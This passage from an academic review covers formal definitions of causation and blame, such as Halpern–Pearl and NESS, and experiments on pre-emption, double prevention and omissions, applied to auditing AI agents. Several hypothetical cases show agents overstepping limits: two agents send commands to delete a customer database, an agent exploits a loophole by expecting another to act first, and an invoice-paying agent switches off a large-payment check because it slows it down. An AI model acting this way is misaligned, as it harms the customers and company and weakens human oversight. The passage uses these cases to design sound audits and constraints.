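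The effect of pivotality depended on the policy and on what participants rated. In one of the voting experiments, which kept 236 participants after exclusions, some people judged votes to change the font of government documents and others judged votes to bring corporal punishment back to schools. Moving from no pivotality to full pivotality raised responsibility ratings by 38 points for the font but only 9 for corporal punishment, and the uncertainty interval for the 9-point effect included zero. Another group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. They judged members who did so about equally wrong whether their votes decided the outcome or only added to a majority, with an estimated pivotality effect of −0.1.

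In the experiment with 24 policies, every participant rated both responsibility and wrongness. With all ratings on a common scale, importance had a weight of 0.72 for responsibility, and surprise had a weight of 0.09. For wrongness, importance had a weight of −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, and surprise had a weight of 0.43. The pattern also appeared in individual participants' ratings. Importance alone best described the responsibility ratings of 31 participants, and surprise alone best described the wrongness ratings of 32.

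This experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that importance counts for less when a policy is bad. Langenhoff and colleagues suspect that a change in wording explains the difference. They had first asked how responsible a member was for corporal punishment being introduced in schools, but now asked how responsible a member was for the policy passing. People may read the first question as moral and the second as causal. Langenhoff and colleagues also write that surprise did not matter more for bad policies, but their regression table shows a small extra weight on surprise for those policies. If a few words can change what "responsible" means to participants, a model's high correlation with their ratings does not yet show that it captures blame.

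None of the voting experiments asked about blame. According to Langenhoff and colleagues, Cushman's finding about punishment also holds for blame, which would place blame between the other two judgments. The direct evidence comes from the dot-clicking game, where blame did follow the causal structure. But failing to click fast enough is a lapse of skill by someone trying to help, which is very different from choosing to do harm.

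When a group of AI agents fails at a shared goal, this evidence supports using pivotality together with criticality to decide which agent an audit should examine first. It gives much less support for using them in a constraint against joining in harm. When all five members of a committee voted to bar people with disabilities from work, people rated the vote's wrongness at 95 out of 100 on average. Yet a member who was certain that at least two of the others would vote for it had a degree of blameworthiness of 0, like the assassin who is certain that the other will shoot.

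## Pre-emption: two people throw rocks at one bottle

When all five members of a committee vote for a policy that needs two votes, every vote plays the same part in the result. In other cases, one event produces the result before another that would have been sufficient can do so. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, yet it seems obvious that Suzy, not Billy, broke it.

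This is late pre-emption, in which the backup is already under way and fails only because the outcome happens first. In early pre-emption, the backup never starts. In Beckers's example, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Black is secretly watching and would have handed Jones a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith if Jones had not used the poison. Billy completed his attempt, whereas Black never had to act, and this difference may matter for blame.

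### The definition applied to Suzy and Billy

Halpern models the late case with five variables, each of which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. With ∧ for "and", the equations are:

- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws it).
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit).
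- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits).

Both throw, so every variable is 1 except BH, which is 0.

Suzy's throw meets the first condition of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because she threw and the bottle shattered. For the second, we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH becomes 0, so neither rock hits and the bottle survives. The third condition holds automatically for a single event, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

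If we set BT to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits. Freezing other variables at their actual values cannot change that, so Billy's throw is not a cause by itself. It is not part of a larger cause either, unlike each assassin's shot in the earlier example. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but the pair is not minimal, because Suzy's throw passes the test alone. Any other bundle that saves the bottle must also include Suzy's throw or her hit, and each of these passes alone. Under the version of the degree of responsibility that fits the modified definition, Suzy gets 1/2, for one event plus one frozen variable, and Billy gets 0.

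The early case works the same way. Suppose P is 1 if Jones poisons Smith, M is 1 if Black manipulates Jones, S is 1 if Jones shoots Smith, and D is 1 if Smith dies. Then M = ¬P, S = M and D = P ∨ S. If we hold M at 0 and set P to 0, Smith lives, so the poisoning is a cause of his death.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Now suppose that the modeller leaves out the two variables for hits. One equation remains:

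BS = ST ∨ BT

This equation has the same form as the one for the two assassins who fire at the same moment, so each throw is now part of a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is still 1/2 and Billy's has risen from 0 to 1/2, even though the modeller has not changed what either of them did.

Halpern defends the larger model by arguing that we pick out Suzy because her rock hit the bottle, and the larger model includes that fact. The modeller need not assume that Suzy's rock always arrives first. The context can determine which rock arrives first, or the modeller can use a separate variable for each moment to represent whether the bottle is broken then.

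But extra detail does not always help. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if one variable records which track the train took, but it becomes a cause if "the train went left" and "the train went right" are separate variables. With separate variables, one can hold "went left" at "no" and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track.

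Halpern would disregard this imagined case because a train does not vanish when the switch points left, so the case is less normal than what happened. But the argument for Suzy also relies on an abnormal case, in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock does not hit it. Normality alone therefore does not justify rejecting the first case and accepting the second.

A poor choice of variables can also affect a published definition of responsibility. The philosophers Braham and van Hees use variables for people's strategies instead of their actions. In the poisoning case, the resulting equation is that Smith dies if Jones poisons him or if Black adopts the plan. Beckers points out that this makes both Jones and Black causes of the death, although Black only watched.

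For an AI system, a rule such as "do not cause harm" is incomplete until someone specifies the causal model's variables. Suppose two software agents each send a command to delete a customer's database. One command deletes it, and the other arrives 200 milliseconds later, when nothing is left to delete. If the model records only who sent a command, both agents are part of the cause. If it also records which command took effect, the later agent has no responsibility. An investigator whose logs round times to the nearest second may be unable to build the more detailed model.

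Under the detailed model, an agent that expects another agent to act first can send a harmful command without breaking the rule. The simpler model closes this loophole, but an auditor who uses it cannot tell the agent that deleted the data from the one whose command arrived too late. A developer might therefore use the simpler model as a constraint and the detailed one in an audit. In both cases, someone other than the agent should choose the variables before anything goes wrong.

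### Rival definitions on the same case

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. This test does not start from what would have happened otherwise. Wright distrusts attempts to define causation with structural equations. Beckers (2020) argues in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that the equations can express Wright's test, because they run from causes to effects just as his causal laws do.

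In Beckers's version of NESS, a set of events is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Suzy's throw does not directly guarantee that the bottle shatters, since the bottle would survive if neither rock hit. But her throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering. NESS allows such chains, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw could affect the bottle only if his rock hit it. His rock does not hit, and Suzy's hit is enough by itself to explain why. His throw is not a necessary element of any sufficient set, so it is not a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same result.

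NESS runs into a problem when Suzy stays at home and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, so the absence of her hit is a necessary element of the sufficient set. Her staying at home guarantees that absence. NESS therefore counts her staying at home as a cause of the broken bottle, which Beckers calls absurd.

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a stricter definition, under which an event is a cause only if it passes the NESS test and some alternative to it fails. This rules out Suzy's staying at home as a cause, but it also rules out her throw in the original case. Her throw passes the test because her rock breaks the bottle, but not throwing would pass too, because Billy's rock would then break the bottle and the NESS test would count her absence as a cause.

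Beckers solves this by comparing the routes. Under counterfactual NESS, an event is a cause if it passes the NESS test along some route and some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome along that route or any part of it. The route from Suzy's throw runs through her hit and then to the bottle. If she stays at home, the route runs through the absence of her hit, then Billy's hit, and then to the bottle. Her throw is a cause because this longer route is not part of the shorter one. If she stays at home, that is not a cause of the bottle's breaking, because the shorter route is part of the longer one.

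Beckers also gives two examples where he thinks the Halpern–Pearl definition fails. In one, his version of the prisoner case, the modified definition counts A's loading of B's gun as part of a cause. Both versions of NESS exclude the loading, because a loaded gun that nobody fires is not a necessary element of any set sufficient for the death.

The other example is a gang whose leader orders the members to join in a murder. They obey, and the leader and members all shoot the victim at the same moment. Let L be 1 if the leader acts and G be 1 if a gang member shoots, with G = L, and let V be 1 if the victim dies, with V = L ∨ G. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have shot, so the leader is a but-for cause. The member's shot is not a cause by itself, because the leader's shot would still have killed the victim. The two together are not a cause either, because a cause must be minimal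 and the leader passes the but-for test alone. Under the modified definition, the member's shot is therefore not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour, who devised the example in their review of Halpern's book, call this "a morally intolerable result".

The table gives the verdicts of four definitions. For Halpern–Pearl, "yes" means a cause or part of a cause. The counterfactual version of NESS gives the answer Beckers wants in every row.

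| Event | But-for | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw, when Suzy's rock hits first | No | No | No | No |
| Suzy's staying at home, when Billy breaks the bottle | No | No | Yes | No |
| A's loading the gun that B never fires | No | Yes | No | No |
| The obedient gang member's shot | No | No | Yes | Yes |

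The gang example is weaker evidence than it seems, because its variable L covers both the leader's order and the leader's shot. If we give the order and the shot separate variables, then under the modified definition no single shot is a cause, but all the shots together are. Each gang member's shot is therefore part of a cause, as each police marksman's shot was in the London siege. We would face the same choice between one variable and two if an AI agent told several others to do something harmful and also joined in.

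The definitions are more closely related than this table suggests. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, gives twelve precise versions of "necessary element of a sufficient set" and proves that one is equivalent to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Beckers also argues that examples alone cannot settle which definition is best, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. The reported verdicts come from a small group of philosophers who know the theories, so it is worth finding out what other people think.

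### When people do not know which cause came first

In the story of Suzy and Billy, we know whose rock arrived first. Investigators often do not. Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), in *Time and Singular Causation*, propose a formula for how confident people should be that a particular cause produced an outcome when a rival cause was also present. Let w be the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome by itself, and r the same probability for its rival. Let α be the probability that the rival gets there first when both are strong enough. Then the probability that the cause produced the outcome is

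w(1 − αr) / (w + r − wr)

Suzy and Billy never miss, so w and r are both 1. Suzy's rock is certain to arrive first, so α is 1 for Billy's throw and the formula gives 0. For Suzy's throw, α is 0 and the formula gives 1. An earlier formula by Cheng and Novick leaves out α, so it gives a probability of 1 that each of them broke the bottle.

The new formula gives the probability that the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the event as a cause or part of one, provided the model has variables for which cause took effect and we consider every way the events could have gone. The experiments therefore also test how well the definition works when people are unsure of the facts.

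Participants in all four experiments read about a medieval kingdom with two watchtowers. When barbarians approached, each tower could send a pigeon to the palace, and the first to arrive set off the alarm. In the first experiment, 384 people watched how quickly each tower reacted and how long its pigeons took to reach the palace. They then read that both towers had sent a pigeon on one occasion, and rated from 0 ("definitely not") to 1 ("definitely") how strongly they believed that a particular tower had caused the alarm. In every condition, one pigeon should have arrived 800 milliseconds before the other.

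| Why one pigeon should have arrived first | Rating of its tower | Rating of the other tower |
|---|---|---|
| It left 800 ms earlier | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| It flew 800 ms faster | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| It left 800 ms later but flew 1,600 ms faster | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| It left 1,600 ms earlier but flew 800 ms slower | 0.69 | 0.42 |

People evidently combined the two times, since neither an early start nor a fast pigeon alone explains all four results. The later tower's rating was well above the 0 that the modified definition gives. But participants had to work out the arrival times from memory, so the ratings may reflect doubt about which pigeon arrived first. They do not show that people treat a pigeon as a partial cause when they know it arrived later.

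In the second experiment, flight times varied from pigeon to pigeon, and 200 people judged an occasion when both towers had sent pigeons at once. As the rival's chance of arriving first rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, the mean rating fell from 0.91 through 0.69, 0.54 and 0.37 to 0.11. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.99 with these averages and at 0.83 with individual ratings.

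Stephan and colleagues then made some pigeons get lost. People should think the slower tower more likely to have caused the alarm when both towers are unreliable than when both are reliable, because the faster pigeon may never arrive. In the third experiment, with 160 people, the slower tower's rating was 0.40 when half of each tower's pigeons arrived and 0.29 when 83 per cent did. The effect was larger in the fourth experiment, which they registered in advance and ran with 384 people. The slower tower's rating was 0.39 when 40 per cent of pigeons arrived and 0.23 when 93 per cent did, while the faster tower's rose from 0.62 to 0.81.

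An auditor who cannot establish which of two AI agents acted first could use the same calculation instead of guessing the order. It would give the probability that each agent caused the harm, but not how much blame the agent deserves. Participants rated only causation, and the scenario was about which tower's crew to honor, not whom to blame.

### When the outcome can be undone

A shattered bottle stays shattered, so Billy's rock can add nothing after Suzy's has hit. Other outcomes last only while something sustains them, like a light that stays on only while someone presses a button. If Suzy presses first and Billy then presses too, either could let go and the light would stay on. Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-Hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, argue that pre-emption works differently when an outcome is reversible in this way. Their account predicts that people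 will judge Suzy and Billy about equally, as they do in ordinary overdetermination.

Three later experiments found no evidence that reversibility affects causal judgments in late pre-emption. These results fit poorly with a model that records the state of the light at each moment, because under the modified definition, once both people are pressing, both are part of the cause of the light being on. If participants still favour whoever pressed first, the modeller would do better to ask what caused the light to come on.

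Suzy's throw also affected how the bottle broke, though not whether it broke. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues treat these as separate aspects of causation in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, and their model of human judgment uses both. The variables for hits in Halpern's model capture a little of the information about how the bottle broke.

### Cases where people agree with the but-for test

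When one event pre-empts another that would have had the same effect, people do not always count the first as a cause. Northcott reports experiments on five stories in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*. In one, two meteorites fall towards a window, and the first shatters it just before the second would have. In another, a hotel guest called Fred returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who gets a free drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons and would have given the new guest one of those if Fred had kept his.

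In one of the other stories, a fielder catches a baseball that was travelling towards the moon but would soon have fallen to the ground. In another, a small country attacks a larger one that was about to invade it. In the third, bad weather ends a one-sided football match early, which makes the leading player the winner. About 40 people rated each story on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the event was a cause) to 7 (strongly disagree). The question about the fielder was whether the catch prevented the ball from reaching the moon, and the question about Fred was whether returning the coupon enabled the new guest to get a drink.

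| Event | Mean rating (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| The first meteorite falls | 2.24 |
| The weather gets worse | 4.62 |
| The small country attacks first | 5.02 |
| Fred returns the coupon | 5.59 |
| The fielder catches the ball | 5.80 |

On average, participants rejected the event as a cause in every story except the meteorites, although the football result was close to neutral. All five stories have the same pre-emption structure. In the coupon story, for example, the receptionist takes a spare coupon only if Fred does not return his, and either coupon is enough for a drink. This story has the same equations as the poisoning case, so the modified definition counts Fred's action as a cause. A definition can therefore match people's judgments about the rocks and meteorites but contradict their judgment about the coupon.

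Northcott looked for features of the stories that might explain this. The largest difference, almost 2.5 points on the scale, was between events that produced something and events that prevented it. Physical contact and the choice between "cause" and "enable" had smaller effects, and whether the outcome seemed designed or intended had the smallest. Northcott suggests that people usually credit an event that would have been enough by itself, but stop doing so when the story draws attention to how inevitable the outcome was. This resembles the finding that people hold a carpenter less responsible when others could easily have stepped in. Northcott's suggestion cannot be the whole explanation, because the window was just as certain to break as the guest was to get a drink.

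The evidence is preliminary because the results come from an unpublished 2011 manuscript, the samples were small, and the stories differ in several ways at once. But even a few reliable reversals would be a problem for a definition that uses only the equations.

Northcott concludes that the but-for test is right about causation and that the intuition about the meteorites is like an optical illusion. The main argument is that science uses causal knowledge to find out which interventions make a difference, which is what the but-for test measures. That may be a good reason to prefer the test in medicine or engineering, but it is a poor one when the aim is to match the blame people assign, because the formula then has to predict the judgments that Northcott would set aside.

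### Billy's share of the blame

Suppose Suzy and Billy were both vandals who meant to break the bottle. Billy did not cause the damage, but he did everything he could to cause it. Beckers says of a similar case that the slower of two assassins is not responsible for the death, though the act is "of course still blameworthy". Northcott notes that people can be to blame for risky actions that lead to no disaster, and that intentions matter morally whatever the outcome. It is therefore important to separate blame for the broken bottle from blame for throwing a rock at it.

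Participants in the pre-emption experiments judged causation, so the results do not show how much people would blame Billy. Cushman's 2008 finding about wrongness and punishment suggests that people would judge Billy's throw to be as wrong as Suzy's, since they had the same intention, but would punish Suzy more because she broke the bottle. If blame works like punishment, as Langenhoff and colleagues say, Billy should get less blame than Suzy but still some.

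The formal measures treat Billy differently. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for Suzy and 0 for Billy, so it doesn't reflect his attempt at all. Beckers's definition of responsibility requires causation, so under it Billy is also not responsible for the broken bottle, and it includes no separate measure of blame for the attempt.

Averaging over what Billy believed can give him a share of the blame. Halpern suggests this for a case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the modified definition counts only the larger polluter as a cause, although the law typically counts both. The smaller polluter still has some degree of blame if it was unsure how much the other would dump.

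To apply the same idea to Billy, let p be the probability he gave to Suzy's throwing, and q the probability he gave to his rock's arriving first if she did. Assume that he was certain not to miss an intact bottle and that holding back would have cost him nothing. If Suzy does not throw, his degree of responsibility is 1. If she throws and his rock arrives first, it is 1/2, and if hers arrives first, it is 0. His degree of blame is therefore

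(1 − p) + pq/2

His degree of blameworthiness is 1 − p, the same as each assassin's, and does not depend on whose rock he expected to arrive first.

| Belief that Suzy will throw (p) | Belief that his rock will arrive first if she does (q) | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
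| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both belief-based measures are above zero for Billy in the first two rows, and the degree of blame is also above zero in the third. But each would be just as high for Suzy if she held the matching beliefs about him, even though she broke the bottle. The degree of responsibility is higher for Suzy but zero for Billy. If people do blame Suzy more than Billy and Billy more than an innocent bystander, no single measure here reproduces that order when the two throwers hold matching beliefs. A weighted sum of the degree of responsibility and the degree of blame would reproduce it in the first three rows, but the experiments on pre-emption give no basis for choosing the weights.

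Billy's degree of blame also depends on which beliefs the calculation uses. If it uses what he knows after the event, that Suzy's rock hit first, his degree of blame falls to 0. To assign him blame for a failed attempt, it has to use the beliefs he had, or should have had, before he threw.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a constraint on an AI agent. An agent that is certain another will do the harm first gets 0 on every measure, even if it sends the same harmful command. If it is wrong about the other agent, its own command would do the damage. A developer could fix this with a separate rule against attempting the harm that applies whatever the agent expects others to do.

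An audit also needs a separate check for attempts. Du and Chen's method discards commands that never reached the outcome, which is a sensible way to find out which agent deleted a database. But its first step would drop an agent in Billy's position, and that agent might act sooner next time.

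## Double prevention: blocking someone who would have prevented harm

In double prevention, a person affects the outcome only by stopping someone else from preventing it, whereas Billy's throw had no effect on the bottle. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) gives an example. Mike accidentally knocks against a bottle of beer. Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him, so the bottle falls and the beer spills. An AI agent that switches off an alarm shortly before someone else makes a mistake is in Peter's position.

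### The equations

O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, write the case as two equations. M is 1 if Mike knocks the bottle, J is 1 if Jack reaches for it, and P is 1 if Peter bumps Jack. C is 1 if Jack catches the bottle, and S is 1 if the beer spills.

- C = J ∧ ¬P (Jack makes the catch if he reaches and Peter does not bump him).
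- S = M ∧ ¬C (the beer spills if Mike knocks the bottle and Jack does not catch it).

All three act, so C is 0 and S is 1. If we set M to 0, the bottle never falls, and if we set P to 0, Jack catches it. So Mike's knock and Peter's bump are both but-for causes of the spill, each with degree of responsibility 1, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition also counts them as causes. Jack's reach is not a cause, since the beer would also have spilled if he had stood still.

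### What people say about Mike and Peter

Henne and O'Neill confirmed in four experiments and three supplementary ones that people tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025), in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, later gave versions of the story to 626 people. Each participant rated one statement, either that Mike's action caused the spill or that Peter's did, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). In the version where both men act by accident, Mike averaged 0.80 and Peter 0.44. Peter's average is only slightly below the neutral point of 0.5, so participants as a group leaned only weakly towards denying that he caused the spill. The formula fails to match these judgments because it treats the two men the same.

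Henne and O'Neill suspected that people give unequal thought to what would have happened if each man had acted differently. Participants agreed more readily that the outcome depended on someone in Mike's role than on someone in Peter's, which partly explained the difference in their causal ratings. In the fourth experiment, 408 people watched a video of a double prevention. Some then described what had happened, while others imagined what would have happened without the event in Peter's role. Imagining this narrowed the gap between the ratings. In a model that O'Neill, Quillien and Henne fitted to the answers, the estimated ratings for Mike's and Peter's roles were 0.89 and 0.44 among people who described the video, and 0.78 and 0.59 among those who imagined the alternative.

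These participants rated causation, not blame. A blame question about the original story might have produced the same ratings for both men, because each had an accident in a bar.

### Producing and depending

An older explanation is that people have two concepts of cause. In the first, a cause produces its effect by passing on force or energy, as Mike's knock does. In the second, the effect only has to depend on the cause, as the spill depends on Peter. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, proposes that people use both and weigh them according to how they explain the event. People explain a deliberate act by its goal, and someone with a goal would often have reached it another way, so the physical process matters less. An accident has no goal, so people can explain it only by its mechanism. If this is right, people should treat a deliberate double preventer almost like someone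 who directly produces the harm.

Lombrozo tested this on 64 people with two stories. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on it, and the music plays. In the other, an employee orders pens, and a colleague disables order cancellations before a third can cancel the order. Participants rated how appropriate it was to call each person a cause, from 1 to 6. Across all versions, the producers (such as Alice) averaged 5.08, the double preventers (such as Carol) 4.66, and the people who tried to prevent the outcome (such as Bob) 1.41. When the producer and the double preventer both acted deliberately, their ratings did not reliably differ. When both acted by accident, the producer's rating was higher.

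Carol may simply seem more important when she wants the music to start. To test this, Lombrozo wrote versions in which Alice and Carol both want it, but the thought of acting makes them so nervous that Alice loses a ball, which happens to hit the button, and Carol stumbles onto the cord. On average, 239 people rated producers 4.94 and double preventers 4.59 when the plans worked normally, and 4.74 and 3.88 when they worked only by luck. Wanting the outcome was evidently not enough to raise the double preventer's rating. But the office story accounted for nearly all of the increase in the gap, from 0.35 to 0.86. In the stereo story, the gap was 0.60 in one version and 0.64 in the other.

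The same participants answered true-or-false questions about what would have happened without each person, and between 88 and 95 per cent were right about the producers and double preventers. Most people who gave Carol a lower rating therefore already knew what a but-for test would have shown, that the music depended on her.

Lombrozo also suggests that a single concept of causation could be enough, because people may prefer causes that would have produced the effect even if the circumstances had been different. Mike's knock would spill a bottle in any bar where nobody was ready to catch it, whereas Peter's bump spills one only if somebody has knocked it and somebody else is about to catch it.

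The model by O'Neill, Quillien and Henne makes a similar idea exact. Suppose people imagine many variations on the story, in which Mike knocks the bottle with probability m, Jack reaches with probability j and Peter bumps him with probability p. Across these variations, each man's action raises the chance of a spill by:

- Mike: 1 − j(1 − p)
- Peter: m × j

For example, when m = 0.8 and p = 0.2, Mike's figure is 0.84 and Peter's is 0.16 if people rarely imagine Jack reaching (j = 0.2). If they usually imagine it (j = 0.9), Mike's figure falls to 0.28 and Peter's rises to 0.72. The full model rescales these differences into correlations, which leaves the order unchanged here.

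If m, j and p instead represent what each man believed before acting, the same expressions give the difference δ that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to define degree of blameworthiness. Unlike the degree of responsibility, that measure can therefore distinguish Mike from Peter.

### A preventer people expected to succeed

If people have only a concept of production, Jack's abilities should not matter, because he never touches the bottle. O'Neill and colleagues varied them in the other two versions of their story, where Peter pushes Jack on purpose. In one, Jack is a skilled juggler and the bottle is easy to reach. In the other, he is slow and the bottle is hard to reach.

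They then wrote five new stories for about 2,000 people. In one, paperwork always makes James tired in the afternoon, and coffee would keep him awake. A barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee, and he gets tired. James drinks coffee every day in one version of the story and almost never in the other.

| Version | Producer's rating | Double preventer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jack about to catch it, Peter bumps him by accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
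| Jack likely to catch it, Peter pushes him | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Jack unlikely to catch it, Peter pushes him | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Five new stories, preventer usual | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Five new stories, preventer unusual | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The degree of responsibility is 1 in every cell. People's ratings shifted towards the double preventer when the prevention was something they would expect, and in the new stories they then rated the double preventer higher than the producer. The size of the shift varied a good deal. In a story about allergies, the double preventer was not rated clearly higher than the producer even when the preventer was usual. In one about lactose, people rated the double preventer higher whether or not the preventer was usual. Still, the general direction is hard to reconcile with a pure production account, and it contradicts the claim that people always judge a double preventer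 leniently.

Experiments on removing a barrier had already produced conflicting results. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Chang in which someone removes a barrier in front of a train, which then knocks over a house of cards. Participants rated this kind of double preventer above 6 out of 7 as a cause. In an experiment by Walsh and Sloman, someone removes a barrier so that a marble can hit a coin, and most participants said this person did not cause the coin to land heads. Walsh and Sloman's story also included another person trying to remove the barrier, and the two experiments asked their questions differently.

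Everyday language is just as unsettled. *Causal reasoning with forces* points out that we would usually say someone who pulls a plug "allows" the water to drain but someone who knocks out a post "causes" the roof to collapse, even though both remove something that was preventing the outcome.

### Who acted last

The order of events also affects people's causal ratings. Thanawala and Erb (2024), in *Revisiting causal pluralism*, used a story about a package that lacks a required label. Anna puts it on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, Clara disconnects the scanner, and the package gets through. Anna is in Mike's role and Clara is in Peter's. People rated Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, but rated Anna higher when Clara acted before Anna or before Brad. The equations are the same in every order, and both women always have degree of responsibility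 1.

Thanawala and Erb regard this as a problem for Lombrozo's account, which predicts low ratings for double preventers who act by accident. The conference version of *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* reports two further experiments, with 400 and 450 people, in which both producers and double preventers received higher causal ratings when they acted intentionally. Lombrozo's account predicts high ratings for producers whether or not they act intentionally.

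Quillien, O'Neill and Henne reply in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* that one concept is enough if people find it easier to imagine recent events going differently. In their fitted model, an imagined alternative keeps the earliest event as it was with probability 0.92, the second with 0.71 and the last with 0.17. Otherwise, the model resamples the event. When Brad acts last, people readily imagine that he never turned on the scanner. The package would then arrive whatever Clara did, so her rating falls.

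This model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings and correctly identified which woman would be rated higher in all four orders. A rival model, in which people favour recent events, reached 0.81 and wrongly predicted a higher rating for Clara when Brad acted last. This is decent evidence against the rival, but Quillien and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the same ratings they were explaining, and there were only eight averages to fit. Thanawala and Erb suggest another explanation, that a scanner disconnected before any package is on the belt never looks like much of a threat.

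Thanawala and Erb also asked whether the package would have arrived without Anna. Nearly all participants correctly said it would not, even in the versions where they gave Anna a low causal rating. Quillien and colleagues answer that an event can be necessary and still seem a weak cause if it would often have failed to bring about the outcome.

Copying this effect of order into an audit would be odd, because an agent that disabled a safeguard a month before an accident would count as less of a cause than one that disabled it a minute before, even if the accident depended equally on each. A better reason for timing to matter is that an agent acting last may know more. If Clara can see the package on the belt and the scanner running, her m and j are both close to 1, and so is her δ. A measure based on beliefs accounts for this without a separate bonus for acting late.

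The preference for later agents may extend to blame. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged two agents whose successive actions led to a death. They estimated a 15 per cent chance that the victim would still have died without the first agent and a 23 per cent chance without the second, so they saw the first as more necessary. Yet they judged the second to be more of a cause and more to blame. The study tested a causal chain rather than double prevention, but it is direct evidence that blame need not follow the but-for test.

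### Failing to act

Suppose Peter had kept out of the way and Jack had watched the bottle fall. Jack's failure to reach would then be a but-for cause of the spill, with degree of responsibility 1, the same as Mike's knock. A structural causal model has no separate category for omissions, so it represents "Jack does not reach" as the value 0 of a variable.

People tend to judge an action to be more of a cause than an inaction with the same result, which psychologists call the action effect. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, tested two explanations for it. An action may seem more causal because it transfers force, or because people find it easier to imagine someone not doing what they did than doing what they did not do.

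In one story, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either moves it into that position or finds it already there and leaves it alone. The 806 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the boat started because of what Ned did or did not do. Another 806 people read overdetermined versions, in which the gear is in neutral, which is also enough to start the boat. A final experiment with 1,695 people used new stories, and its first version required two conditions to both hold.

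| Situation | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ned's boat and similar stories, one condition needed | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| The same stories, overdetermined | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| New stories, both conditions needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| New stories, overdetermined | 3.26 | 4.50 |

The preference reverses when the outcome is overdetermined. A theory based on force does not predict this, since changing the lock takes the same effort whether or not the gear is in neutral. The other explanation does, because if people readily imagine Ned not touching the lock, they notice that the boat would have started anyway, so his action seems to matter less. Evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Henne and colleagues measured which alternatives people considered relevant, but a replication found no sign that relevance explained the effect.

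The formulas again give Ned's action and inaction the same degree of responsibility, which is 1 when the outcome depends on the lock and 1/2 when it is overdetermined. In the ordinary case, the formula is not much stricter than people, who still rated inaction well over 5 out of 7. But Ned was at the controls, checked the lock and decided to leave it, so these results do not show how people would judge one of many people who might have stepped in.

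Starting a boat is also not a harm, and participants did not rate blame. Henne and colleagues cite other research in which people judge harmful actions morally worse than equally harmful omissions, and some evidence that causal judgments help explain the difference. They would expect the moral difference to reverse in overdetermined cases too, but their experiments did not test that.

### An AI agent that removes a safeguard

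Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and switches off a check on unusually large payments because the check slows it down. A clerk later types an extra zero, and the company loses money. The clerk corresponds to Mike, the check to Jack and the agent to Peter, so the clerk and the agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

The figures are very different when calculated before the agent acts. Suppose that 1 payment in 100 contains such an error and that the check catches 95 per cent of errors. For a single payment, switching off the check raises the chance of a loss by 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095. Over 100 independent payments, it raises the chance of at least one loss from about 0.05 to 0.63, a difference of nearly 0.59. If we ignore the cost of the delay, these differences are the agent's degrees of blameworthiness. A constraint that scores one payment at a time would assign the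 decision almost no blame, so the calculation has to cover the whole period for which the check will be off.

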